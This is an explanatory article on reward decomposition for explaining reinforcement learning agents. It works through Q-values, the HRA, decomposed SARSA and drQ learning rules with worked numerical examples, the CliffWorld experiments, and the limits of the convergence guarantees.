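# Reward decomposition for explaining reinforcement learning agents

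## What an agent's value estimate does and does not tell us

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent usually gives each available action a single score and takes the action with the highest one. These scores show how the agent ranks the actions, but not why. Reward decomposition recovers part of the reason. The developer splits the reward into named components, such as fuel, safety and speed, and the agent learns a separate forecast for each. To find out why the agent braked, someone can then compare its forecasts for braking with its forecasts for driving on, and may find that braking loses a little time but avoids a likely collision.

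Reward decomposition is a method in explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers in the field. Among methods that explain a single action, the largest group (54 papers) identifies the features of the situation that mattered most to the choice. Another 31 papers explain an action by what the agent expects to follow from it. Ten of those 31 use expected reward, and eight of those ten use reward decomposition.

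### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some *state*, which consists of its position, its battery charge, and the rooms that are still dirty. It picks an *action*, such as driving to the kitchen or driving to the rug beside its charging dock. The state then changes, partly by chance, and the robot receives a number called the *reward*. Suppose the designer gives 5 points for cleaning the kitchen and 2 for cleaning the rug, and subtracts 20 if the battery runs out before the robot gets back to its dock. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state.

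An agent that looked only at the next reward would never set off for the kitchen, because the drive itself earns nothing. It also has to count later rewards, by convention at a discount. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%.

The *Q-value* of an action puts these pieces together. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

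Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The E stands for the average over all chance outcomes. Suppose the robot's battery is low. If it drives to the kitchen, it earns nothing on the first step and 5 points for cleaning on the second. On the third step, the drive home, the battery has a one in five chance of running flat, which carries a 20-point penalty. The Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 0.2 × (−20) = 1.26. The rug is next to the dock, so going there carries no risk, and its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so under this policy the robot cleans the rug.

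### Learning the values

That calculation used the odds of a flat battery. A learning agent does not know the odds and has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. When the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in a new state s′, it computes a target: the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Then it moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target. Saulières writes the rule as

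Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state, and the learning rate α fixes the size of the correction. Say the robot's estimate for driving to the kitchen stands at 0, and its estimate for cleaning once it is there stands at 1.4. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, and a learning rate of one half lifts the estimate from 0 to 0.63. Further visits close the rest of the gap.

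An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never discover a better one, so it explores during training. Commonly, it takes a random action with some small probability ε and the highest-rated, or greedy, action otherwise. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), another standard method, differs from Q-learning in how it treats these random moves. Its target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, random or not, while Q-learning uses the value of the greedy action. If the vacuum cleaner is at the top of a staircase and one in ten of its moves is random, some of those moves send it down the stairs, so SARSA rates the strip of floor along the edge lower than Q-learning does. Developers usually switch exploration off once training ends, and the SARSA values then describe an agent that performs slightly worse than the one in use.

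With a handful of states, the estimates fit in a table. Games and robots have too many states for that, so a neural network replaces the table. The network takes a description of the state and outputs one Q-value per action. It also does this for states the agent has never visited, but those values are extrapolations and can be wrong.

Some agents choose actions without comparing Q-values. In an actor-critic agent, for example, one network, the actor, picks the actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

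### What one number leaves out

Q-values rank the actions, and because they are in the same units as the reward, the gaps between them show how much the choice matters. For the robot, choosing between actions worth 1.8 and 1.26 matters less than choosing between actions worth 1.8 and −15. But a Q-value sums rewards over time, averages over chance outcomes, and combines different kinds of reward. The kitchen's 1.26 is the sum of 4.5 for a clean floor and −3.24 for the risk of a flat battery. A barely dirty room with no such risk could have the same value. Reward decomposition separates the kinds of reward, but in its basic form it still sums over time and averages over chance outcomes.

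*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with a car that swerves in a racing game. Swerving may have brought the car closer to the goal, which earns reward, or helped it avoid an obstacle and the penalty for crashing. With invented Q-values of 8 for swerving and 5 for driving straight, the 3-point difference could come from a better racing line on an empty track, or from a detour that loses 2 points of progress but avoids 5 points of expected crash penalty. We can't tell which from the two Q-values alone.

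Yet the two cases call for different responses. If the obstacle were removed, a car that had swerved to take a better line would still swerve, while one that had swerved to avoid a crash would drive straight. A developer who finds the swerving excessive would examine the reward for progress in the first case. In the second, they would examine the size of the crash penalty and whether the network overestimates the danger. A developer with a simulator could tell the cases apart by deleting the obstacle and running it again. Separate forecasts for each reward could give the answer without the extra run, if the forecasts are accurate.

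The racing car is a thought experiment, but Erwig, Fern and colleagues met the same problem with an agent they had trained, described in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. The agent walks across a grid for at most 100 steps and collects fruit worth 2 points each, while lightning strikes at random. A strike takes away a point and ends the game. In one position, moving right had the highest of the four Q-values, but they could not tell from those values which fruit the agent was heading for, or whether lightning had lowered the values of the other directions. They write that a single Q-value "compresses the knowledge about the problem into a single value."

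### Rewards that begin as sums

The designer's code often contains the missing information. Erwig and colleagues point out that anyone who writes a reward function has to think about the distinct circumstances in which reward arises, so the natural components tend to be obvious to them. The program calculates each component, adds them up and passes the agent the total. The fruit game has nine components, one for each of the eight places where fruit lies and one for lightning. Ordinary training doesn't use the components' names, which are dropped when the components are added.

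Juozapaitis and colleagues take Dota 2 as their example of a reward with many parts. In this computer game two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI trained an agent for it, OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list some twenty named terms in its reward. A few of them give the flavour:

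| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 |

Winning is the goal. Nearly everything else on the list is shaping reward, extra reward that the designer adds to guide learning towards that goal. A game runs to about 20,000 steps, so a win or loss at the end gives the agent very little information about which steps mattered. In a small trial, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, but needed far more experience to do so.

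The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward, gradually scales down every term except the reward for winning or losing over the course of the game, and shares part of each hero's reward with teammates. These steps only add, subtract or scale rewards, so the program could have kept each term separate and labeled throughout. It outputs one number per hero because the learning method needs only one.

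A little arithmetic shows how much the total can hide. The baseline runs in that trial used a time horizon of 180 seconds, which means that a reward loses nearly two-thirds of its weight for every three minutes of delay. A game lasts about 45 minutes. At the opening, the 5 points for winning therefore count for less than a millionth of their face value, and the critic's estimate consists almost wholly of gold, health, towers and other shaping terms. An observer who read a high value in the first minute as a forecast of victory would be mistaken. (For the chance of winning, OpenAI used a separate predictor.)

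Reward terms can also be misleading even when they are named. The designers set a reward of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and without the penalty the total reward would have been too high. A reader who saw only the −0.6 would wrongly conclude that the agent is discouraged from killing heroes.

OpenAI Five is also an actor-critic agent, so it does not choose moves by comparing Q-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite Dota 2 for how its reward is made up and do not try to explain how OpenAI Five played. Their method is for agents that learn Q-values.

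### Where the idea came from

Researchers were splitting rewards well before anyone used the parts as explanations. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split them to build a complex agent out of simpler ones. Each subagent had its own reward and learned its own Q-values, and a central arbitrator chose the action with the highest sum. The combined agent behaved optimally when the subagents learned by SARSA, but not when each ran Q-learning on its own. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split rewards to speed up learning. A forecast about one pellet or one ghost depends on only a few features of a game, so a network can learn it more easily than a forecast about everything at once. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) gave each object in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man its own reward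 and scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. They accepted that the action with the highest summed forecast might not always be the best one. Erwig and colleagues (2018) were the first to use the parts for explanation. They saw that Russell and Zimdars' scheme, with reward types in place of subagents, already produced separate forecasts for each fruit and for lightning (later authors call this decomposed SARSA). They subtracted one action's forecasts from another's and called the result a reward difference explanation. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues checked whether the learning rules were suitable for explanation. They found that HRA can play well even when its separate forecasts don't match what the agent will go on to do, a flaw that had mattered less to researchers who only wanted a good score.

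## Splitting a value into named components

In reward decomposition, the program passes the agent a *reward vector*, a list with one entry for each component, instead of a total. A delivery robot that bumps into a cart might receive (delivery 0, energy −1, collision −20), where an ordinary agent would receive −21. Juozapaitis and colleagues write R_c(s,a) for the component c reward the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The agent still maximises the sum of the entries, so the task stays the same.

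The *component value* Q_c(s,a) is a Q-value computed from one entry alone. It is the discounted reward of kind c to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

Q_c^π(s,a) = E[ R_c(s₀,a₀) + γR_c(s₁,a₁) + γ²R_c(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here π is whatever policy the agent follows, which may be far from the best policy for component c.

### Why the components add up

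MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each component a weight w_c, so that the total reward is R(s,a) = Σ_c w_c R_c(s,a). They prove that the values combine in the same way for any fixed policy. Leaving out the condition that the robot starts in state s with action a, which is the same in every line, the proof runs:

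Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t) ]

= E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c w_c R_c(s_t,a_t) ]

= E[ Σ_c w_c Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_c w_c E[ Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_c w_c Q_c^π(s,a)

The second line replaces the reward with the weighted sum of its components. The third adds up the same numbers component by component instead of step by step. The fourth follows from the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This is true even when the quantities depend on one another, for example if collisions tend to make deliveries late.

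Every expectation uses the same policy and discount factor. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022), which studies a broad family of algorithms with split rewards, also requires all components to share one discount factor. The list of components must also be complete. When MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, they had to treat this bonus as another component.

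The sum is linear, but each component R_c can be nonlinear because the proof doesn't depend on its form. For example, a collision penalty can grow with the square of the robot's speed, or apply only when the robot is both moving fast and close to a person. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this makes the assumption less restrictive than it sounds, and that many existing rewards already satisfy it. In the eight simulated control tasks they used, the code computed the reward as a sum of separate terms, so they only had to expose those terms.

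### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse, with γ = 0.9. Each step of driving costs 1 point of energy. The short route takes one step and carries a 0.2 probability of a collision, which costs 20 points but doesn't end the trip. The delivery earns 10 points one step later. Its component values are:

- delivery: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- energy: −1
- collision: 0.2 × (−20) = −4

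The long route takes three steps and has no risk of collision. The delivery reward arrives after a three-step delay and is worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. The energy penalties add up to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71.

| Route | Delivery | Energy | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Long | 7.29 | −2.71 | 0 | 4.58 |

A greedy robot takes the long route. The totals show only that this route is better by 0.58. The components show that it is worse by 1.71 on delivery and 1.71 on energy, but better by 4 on collision risk. The short route's collision component of −4 is still an average over trips with and without a collision.

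### One policy for every component

The identity fails if the components' values are based on different futures. For example, the robot could have a third option of waiting in the loading bay for one step without penalty. Its policy is to take the long route afterwards, so the values for waiting are 0.9 times those for the long route. That gives 6.56 for delivery, −2.44 for energy, 0 for collisions and 4.12 in total.

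Valuing each component under the policy that suits it best can give a total that no policy can earn. After waiting, the best plan for delivery is the short route, worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the best plan for energy and collisions is never to leave the bay, worth 0 each. The total of 8.1 is higher than the 4.58 that the best single policy can earn, because it combines a quick delivery with the safety of standing still. The same method gives lower totals for setting off (4 for the short route and at most 6.29 for the long one), so a robot that chose by these totals would wait. It would face the same totals at every step, so it would never deliver the parcel.

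HRA builds its sums this way, so its highest-scoring action is not always the best one. But van Seijen and colleagues also show that the sum is exact when every component assumes an agent that moves at random. The components therefore need to assume the same policy, but it doesn't have to be a good one.

Fatemi and Tavakoli are more sceptical of component values. In their algorithms, as in drQ, every component assumes that the next action will be the best one for the total. They conclude that a single component's value is meaningful only in the sum, and can't be read as, for example, the expected return from that component. This seems too strong. Once the policy has settled, an accurate component value is the expected return from that component under that policy, though not the highest return the component could get. Anyone could check the −4 by sending the robot down the short route a thousand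 times and averaging the collision penalties.

### What the weights allow

In the table, every weight is 1, and the 20-point penalty for a collision is part of the component. The designer could instead record a collision as −1 and give it a weight of 20. The component value for the short route would then be −0.2, the negative of the collision probability, and multiplying by the weight would give −4 again. This separates the agent's prediction of what will happen from how much the designer cares about it.

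An agent's forecasts and the weights it gives to different outcomes can be wrong independently. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. Separate forecasts might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may think the robot overestimates the risk to the dog, which is a fault in the forecast, or may accept the forecast but think so small a risk was worth taking, which is a fault in the weights.

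Weights also let a developer re-evaluate a policy without new training. If the warehouse pads its carts and the penalty for a collision falls by half, the short route's value is 9 − 1 − 2 = 6, which is higher than the long route's 4.58. The two routes tie when the penalty for a collision is 17.1 points.

The new totals still describe the old policy, however. Suppose the weight on energy is multiplied by ten. The short route is now worth 9 − 10 − 4 = −5 and the long route 7.29 − 27.1 = −19.81. Waiting for a step is worth −17.83, because under the old policy the robot then takes the long route. The short route has the highest total of the three, but the robot would do better by staying in the bay for good, which earns 0. None of the re-added totals reflects this, since the robot never stays there under the old policy. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method,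 because a developer cannot tell from the new weights what to expect once the agent has retrained for them. If the values are exact, a standard theorem guarantees that picking the action with the highest re-added total at every step gives a policy no worse than the old one. Here it raises the value from −19.81 to −5.

The identity holds whether or not the components are meaningful. Fatemi and Tavakoli put gains in one component and the size of losses in another, with weights of +1 and −1. They also sort rewards by size, so a reward of 50 enters the component for large rewards as 0.5, with a weight of 100. Both splits can help an agent learn, but neither would explain much to a person, so the designer still has to choose meaningful components. Large weights also magnify errors. With a weight of 100, an error of 0.1 in a component's forecast shifts the total by 10.

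### Related ways of splitting a value

Several other methods in reinforcement learning split a value into parts, and the names are easy to confuse.

**Splitting among agents.** *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) trains a team that receives a single shared reward, and learns one value per agent so that the values roughly add up to the team's. Training corrects only the sum, so adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of another's would fit the data equally well. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) notes that an agent's value does not by itself estimate an expected return, and replaces the sum with a nonlinear mixture. Someone can check each part of a value only if the program records a reward for that part.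 The program records one for the robot's collisions, and Russell and Zimdars' subagents each had their own, but no reward is recorded for one agent's share of a team value.

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* divides a task into stages and gives each stage its part of the value. In one of its examples, a taxi loses 1 point per action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. The trip takes ten actions, so its value is 10. MAXQ splits this into −1 for the first move, 0 for the rest of the drive to the passenger, −1 for the pickup and 12 for everything after that, which is the 20 for the delivery minus 8 for the remaining actions. Reward decomposition would split the same value into 20 for the delivery and −10 for the actions. Each of its parts covers one kind of reward over the whole future, whereas a MAXQ part covers every kind of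 reward from one stage. Juozapaitis and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. A value can also be split by time step.

**Multi-objective learning** uses the same reward vector but often leaves the weights open. Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers who fix the weights in advance are guessing at the preferences of the people affected. They would rather compute many policies with different trade-offs, for example between hydroelectric power, irrigation and flood risk at a reservoir, and let the decision-makers choose. This approach produces a set of policies to choose from, whereas reward decomposition produces one policy with a separate forecast for each reward component.

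**Successor features.** Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features and learn the expected discounted total of each feature, which is the same algebra as above. They aim to reuse old policies on new tasks. For each old policy, the agent adds up the stored totals using the new task's weights, then takes the action that scores highest under any of the policies. Unlike components used for explanation, these features don't need names. Some of the agents learned the features from data and worked well although nobody had said what each feature stood for. If the features are delivery, energy and collisions, the two methods compute identical numbers.

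### Objectives that are not weighted sums

Some objectives can't be split this way. Suppose a warehouse scores its robots by the number of parcels delivered times the share that arrive intact. Ten parcels at 80% score 8, but the 8 doesn't divide sensibly into points for speed and points for care, since the score drops to zero if either factor does. Objectives like this are common where fairness matters. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of Nash social welfare, which multiplies together the benefits that different people receive.

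A designer might also care about whoever is worst off, and so want to maximise a minimum. Suppose one delivery policy flips a coin each morning to decide which of two neighbourhoods gets ten parcels and which gets none, while another delivers four parcels to each every day. Ignoring discounting, the component values are 5 and 5 for the coin-flipping policy and 4 and 4 for the steady one. The coin-flipping policy scores higher on any sum with positive weights and on the minimum of the averages, 5 against 4. But it leaves one neighbourhood with nothing every day, so its average daily minimum is 0, against 4 for the steady policy.

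*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best policy can depend on whether a designer applies a formula to the reward at each step, to the totals of one episode (one complete run of the task, such as a day's deliveries), or to the average totals over many episodes. If the formula is a weighted sum, however, the same policy is best in all three cases. The designer can compute a minimum of averages from the component values by taking their minimum instead of adding them. But the component values aren't enough to compute an average of daily minimums, because they are averages over many days and don't preserve each day's totals.

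Thresholds on a total also cause problems for learning. Q-learning adds the reward received now to the value of what comes later, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a nonlinear formula does not distribute over this sum. For example, suppose a robot incurs a 10-point penalty for using more than 3 units of energy on a trip. If it uses 2 units now and 2 later, it should be penalized, but it won't be if the program judges each part separately. Shaping rewards can make matters worse, because adding them to a quantity that has a threshold can push it past the threshold when nothing real has changed. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that shaping may need to be a separate objective in such cases.

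A designer who wants each component to meet a threshold cannot always achieve this by changing the weights. Suppose one policy scores 10 for delivery and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for delivery and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 on both. If the designer requires at least 3 on each, only the third policy qualifies, but with any positive weights, one of the other two has a higher weighted sum. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy of this kind, which meets a threshold but cannot be found by any method based on weighted sums.

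Rewriting the reward can sometimes restore the identity. If the robot's state includes the energy it has used so far, the program can subtract the 10 points on the step that crosses the limit, which makes the penalty an ordinary component. The program could likewise add the change in a product or a minimum to the reward at each step, but only as one joint component. Rewriting doesn't work for a threshold on an average over many episodes, because the state within one episode does not determine that average.

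Mertens and colleagues describe a case where several of these situations arise together. A company assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The most skilled worker absorbs a dose of about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task. Harm rises steeply at a daily dose of around 25, so each day is fairly safe. But it also rises steeply at a monthly dose of around 400, and 30 such days add up to 525. A component for daily harm would add up like any other, but it would rate this schedule as safe because it doesn't account for the monthly total. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to limit daily, monthly and long-run exposure together, and that each existing method handles only one of the three.

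## Learning components that match what the agent will do

The component values for the delivery robot were calculated from known odds. When an agent learns these values from experience, their meaning depends on which later actions the learning rule uses to estimate them. These can be the actions the agent will take after training, the partly random ones it takes during training, or the ones that would maximize a single component. To explain the trained agent, a developer needs values based on the actions it will take after training.

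### Three rules for the next action

HRA, decomposed SARSA and decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) have almost everything in common. All three move old estimates part of the way towards a target after each step, as ordinary Q-learning does, but separately for each component c. The target is the component's reward plus the discounted component value of some next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues write all three methods as one algorithm in which only the choice of next action differs:

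| Method | Target for component c | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′) | The best one for component c alone |
| Decomposed SARSA | r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a_next) | The one the exploring agent takes |
| drQ | r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) | The one with the highest total, a⁺ = argmax Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′) |

Suppose a delivery robot can accept a sure job, which earns 7 points for parcels and 7 for letters and ends its day. Or it can drive to a fork in the road, which earns nothing in itself. The left road leads to a parcel job worth 10 points and the right road to a letter job worth 9, and the robot has time for only one of them. With no discounting, the sure job is best, at 14 points. The three rules value the drive to the fork like this:

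| Method | Parcels | Letters | Total | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 9 | 19 | Fork |
| Decomposed SARSA | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | Sure job |
| drQ | 10 | 0 | 10 | Sure job |

HRA calculates the value of parcels as if the robot will turn left and the value of letters as if it will turn right. The robot drives to the fork, turns left because 10 is more than 9, and earns 4 points less than it would have from the sure job. An explanation based on these values would also be wrong, because it would show the fork as better by 3 on parcels and by 2 on letters, even though the robot will deliver no letters.

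drQ compares the totals at the fork, finds that left wins, and uses left for both components. The fork is then worth 10 for parcels and 0 for letters, and the robot takes the sure job.

The SARSA figures are based on the robot picking a road at random 20% of the time. Half of those picks are the right road, so it turns right on 10% of visits and left on 90%. That gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for parcels and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for letters.

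### Why HRA overestimates

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace HRA's error to the order of two operations. HRA takes the maximum for each component and then adds, while the agent has to add first and then take the maximum:

Σ_c max Q_c(s,a) ≥ max Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every component at once. The excess does harm because it raises some options more than others, and it is largest for those that keep several conflicting rewards within reach. HRA therefore tends to favour putting off the decision, as the robot did when it waited for ever in its loading bay.

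Laroche and colleagues call a state of this kind an attractor, and they found examples in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. In one position, three fruits worth a point each lie two steps away in different directions, with a wall on the fourth side. With γ = 0.9, a step towards one fruit is worth 0.9 for that fruit and 0.729 for each of the other two, which are now three steps away, for a total of 2.36. A step into the wall leaves the agent where it is, so each fruit is still worth 0.81 and the total is 2.43. Because this total is higher, the agent keeps walking into the wall.

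A lower discount factor can remove the problem, and in this position any γ below 0.5 is enough. Laroche and colleagues prove that a deterministic maze has no attractors if the agent can undo any move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is 1/3, and at that value a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its size.

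### Learning from the actions actually taken

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) explains why Russell and Zimdars' subagents chose well together with SARSA but not with Q-learning. A subagent does not control what the agent does, but Q-learning updates its values as if the agent will next take the action that subagent values most. This biases the sum of the subagents' values away from the best joint policy. SARSA instead updates each subagent's values using the action the whole agent took.

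But SARSA's values still include the effect of the random moves made during training. Once the developer switches exploration off, the robot at the fork never turns right, so the forecast of 0.9 for letters is false. The bias can also change the ranking. If the sure job gave a total reward of 9.95, SARSA would rank it above the fork, which it values at 9.9, although a robot without random moves would get 10 from the fork. Some participants in a later user study noticed this kind of bias in an agent's forecasts.

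Juozapaitis and colleagues object to reducing SARSA's bias by exploring less, because an explanation compares the chosen action with actions the agent rejected. The agent must keep trying those actions to learn accurate values for them. With tabular values, SARSA does learn the right values in the limit if exploration fades slowly enough, which is why its bias is consistent with Russell and Zimdars' result that it reaches an optimal policy. In an ordinary training run, though, the values of rejected actions would rest on little recent experience. drQ can keep exploring because its target uses the greedy action regardless of what the agent does next.

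### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules with neural networks. Their drDQN applies drQ's rule to the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural-network form of Q-learning. Each component has its own network, though the networks may share their early layers. The agent stores its experiences and trains on random batches of them. For each stored step, the program uses a delayed copy of the networks to find the action with the highest total value across components in the new state. Each component's target is its reward plus the copy's discounted value for that action, or the reward alone if the episode ended on that step. The program refreshes the copy only occasionally, so the targets don't shift with every update. The network versions of HRA and SARSA differ only in the next action, which SARSA draws afresh from the exploring policy.

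The test problem, CliffWorld, is a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasure chests. The agent loses 10 points for reaching a cliff and gains 10 for gold, 1 for the upper chest and 15 for the lower one. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest. The reward vector has one entry each for cliff, gold, monster and treasure. The best policy goes around and along a line of cliffs to the lower chest while avoiding the monster.

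In learning curves averaged over five runs, drDQN and SARSA reached the optimal policy and HRA did not. The grid is small enough to calculate true component values, so Juozapaitis and colleagues could also check the learned values. At successive points in training, they computed exactly what each component would earn under the agent's current greedy policy and averaged the absolute differences from the learned values. The differences fell to nearly zero for drDQN and SARSA but stayed large for HRA.

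The component values also showed why HRA failed. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent moved right, hit the edge of the grid, and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out. Its treasure forecasts were close to those of the other agents, but it also forecast gold for the three moves that don't end the episode. The gold component had learned that the agent could still fetch the gold after hitting the edge, and the treasure component had learned that the agent could still step up to the treasure.

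With γ = 0.99 and distances invented for illustration, taking a 15-point treasure now is worth 15. Bumping into the wall first lowers the treasure's value to 14.85, but gold ten steps away adds 9.04, for a total of 23.89. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall and collects neither.

The CliffWorld results are good evidence against using HRA's rule as a basis for explanations, but they don't distinguish drQ from SARSA. SARSA's small error is surprising because the exploring agent still made 10% of its moves at random. In a cell with a cliff on one side, a quarter of those random moves go over the edge, which adds about 0.25 points of expected penalty per step. Averaging the error over all states and components may have hidden errors of that size.

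Each network was also just a single linear layer with one input for every grid cell, which van Seijen and colleagues point out amounts to a table. The near-zero error is therefore weak evidence about how accurate the components would be when a deep network has to extrapolate to new states.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each of drQ's components Q_c(s,a) converges with probability 1 to Q_c^{π*}(s,a), its true value under the optimal policy π*. The agent must keep a table with an entry for every state and action, and update every entry infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both requirements on the rates.

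Half of this follows from older results. Laroche and colleagues show that if every component sees the full state, adding up drQ's component updates gives exactly the Q-learning update for the total, so the total converges whenever Q-learning does.

Convergence is harder to prove for the components. Standard proofs require the update to be a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by a fixed factor. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that drQ's update does not appear to have this property. At the fork, a small change in the estimates can cause a large change in the targets. If the estimates are 10 for the left road and 9.9 for the right, raising the letter estimate by 0.2 makes right the greedy choice. The target for parcels then drops from 10 to 0, and the target for letters rises from 0 to 10.1.

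The proof sketch addresses this by showing that the update becomes a contraction after a finite number of steps and that the values converge to the correct ones. In the fork, the true totals are 10 and 9. Once both estimates are within half a point of the truth, the estimate for left stays higher. From then on, drQ is only estimating the components of a fixed policy, so its update is an ordinary contraction.

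*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits forecasts by time step instead of by kind of reward. Its method, which also has a convergence proof, builds on one that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Like drQ, it can learn about one policy while following another.

### When two actions tie

The argument about the fork depended on left being strictly better than right. If the letter job is worth 10 instead of 9, both roads are worth 10. A robot that always turns left in a tie then has component values of (10, 0) for parcels and letters, one that always turns right has (0, 10), and one that tosses a coin has (5, 5). All three policies are optimal because each has a total value of 10, so "the component values of the optimal policy" is ambiguous.

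The robot still takes the sure job, but the explanation changes. Compared with a fork at (10, 0), the sure job scores 3 points lower on parcels and 7 higher on letters. Compared with a fork at (0, 10), it scores 7 points higher on parcels and 3 lower on letters.

If the rewards are partly random, the components may never settle, because sampling noise keeps changing which road has the higher estimated total, and the targets switch each time. The theorem's stated conditions allow ties, and the proof sketch, which leaves the details to a longer version of the paper, doesn't cover them. The theorem also needs to require that each state has a single best action, or that all its best actions lead to the same component values.

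In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn the whole probability distribution of the reward vector. They prove that the full distribution converges for a fixed policy, but for an agent that keeps choosing the action with the highest total, they prove convergence only for the expected total, not for the individual components.

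*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how ties between actions disturb learned vectors of values. For deterministic problems, it proposes breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first action in the list. For explanations to match what the deployed agent does, the agent would have to use the same rule. A fixed rule helps much less when rewards are random, because two noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal. The program would have to treat totals within some small margin as tied.

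Near-ties matter more in practice than exact ones. If the letter job is worth 9.99, the theorem holds and the correct components are (10, 0). But a network whose totals are off by 0.02 may learn (0, 9.99) instead. It would lose almost no reward, but its components would be nearly the reverse of the correct ones.

### From tables to networks

*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) proves that Q-learning with function approximation, where a formula with adjustable weights replaces the table, cannot be guaranteed to converge with the usual ε-greedy exploration. This is true even with only two weights. Q-learning is drQ with a single component, so no general convergence guarantee can exist for drQ with networks either.

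Later writers sometimes state the theorem without its limits. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) reports that drQ's components converge, "ensuring accurate explanations" of the optimal policy, and adds that the approach extends to deep Q-networks. The method does work with deep Q-networks, but without the convergence guarantee. Developers who use networks can instead run the trained agent many times and compare the reward received for each component with the amount predicted.

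### What HRA is good at

HRA learns each component without considering the others. This speeds up learning because each component can leave out most of the state, but it also spoils HRA's explanations.

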